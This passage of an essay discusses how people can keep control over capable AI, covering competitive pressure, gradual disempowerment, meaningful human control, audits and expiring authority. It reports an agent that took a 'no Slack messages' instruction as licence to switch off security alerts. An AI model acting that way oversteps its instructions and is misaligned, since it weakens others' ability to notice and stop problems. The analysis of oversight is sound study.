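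Developers of AI face the same pressure. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu promised to keep human oversight of AI that helps improve AI, citing concerns about losing control. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero". The two aims are compatible as long as oversight takes little time, but if it became the slowest step, the company would have to decide which aim to put first.

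Competition doesn't always favour removing human reviewers. Liability for mistakes can make a reviewer worth the expense, and some customers will pay for a person who can explain a decision. A rule that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of skipping review. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* mentions two attempts at common rules for AI research. US Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill in September 2026 to ban self-improving AI, and OpenAI asked the United States to lead the development of global standards.

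*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes the argument further. It argues that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill those roles, institutions would have less reason to serve those interests, even if no AI system ever rebelled. Laws or voters could counteract this change in incentives, but it is still a problem for anyone who expects people to keep the power to set goals once they are no longer useful for the work.

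### Moving control from cases to goals and rules

If people can no longer improve individual decisions, one response is to let the model make them while people control the goals and rules and keep the power to stop it. A patient doesn't need to be better at diagnosis than a doctor to decide they would rather live with a bad knee than have surgery. Similarly, a model's greater accuracy wouldn't determine how the residents should weigh wrongful closures against missed dangers.

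This also uses people's time better. The agency's engineers would need 500 hours to judge every building. If the agency instead spent 50 hours debating one closure rule, it could discuss that rule more thoroughly than it could discuss any single building.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, makes the idea more exact by setting two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, which the paper calls tracking. It must also be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action.

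The main objection to moving control upwards comes from the tracing condition. People who no longer understand the cases may not understand what their rules do. The agency's engineers learned to ask about landslides because someone looked at an undamaged house and noticed the slope above it. A committee that saw only accuracy figures would have had no reason to change the form.

People who set a goal for an AI agent also depend on the agent to interpret it as they intended. OpenAI has described an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Infobae, the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts, which weakened other people's ability to notice a problem and stop it. Someone familiar with the work might have foreseen this ambiguity, but nobody can foresee every ambiguity in the instructions they give.

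People might keep enough understanding by continuing to judge some cases themselves. The agency's audit sample would also serve this purpose, since engineers judge those buildings without seeing the model's decisions. They would stay in practice and keep seeing unusual cases that should lead to changes in the rules. This takes little effort and is probably the best single precaution, though it won't reveal errors the engineers can't recognize.

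Another reply is that people can judge a rule by its results. Grimon and Mills judged a child-welfare tool by children's hospital admissions, without needing to know which individual decisions were right. Voters judge governments similarly, without following every decision. This works well when harm shows up soon and someone outside the system counts it, but badly for rare disasters and for any outcome that the AI itself measures and reports.

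A more radical answer is to make stopping the default. The model's authority could expire every month unless named people renewed it, which they could do only after an audit that met a standard set in advance. Nobody would have to spot a fault for the system to stop, and a model that became too hard to audit would lose its authority.

That threat is credible only if the organisation can manage without the model. With six engineers, the earthquake agency could judge 10,000 buildings by hand in a little over ten working days. With only one, it would need about 63, and the director would be under great pressure to renew the model's authority whatever the audit found.
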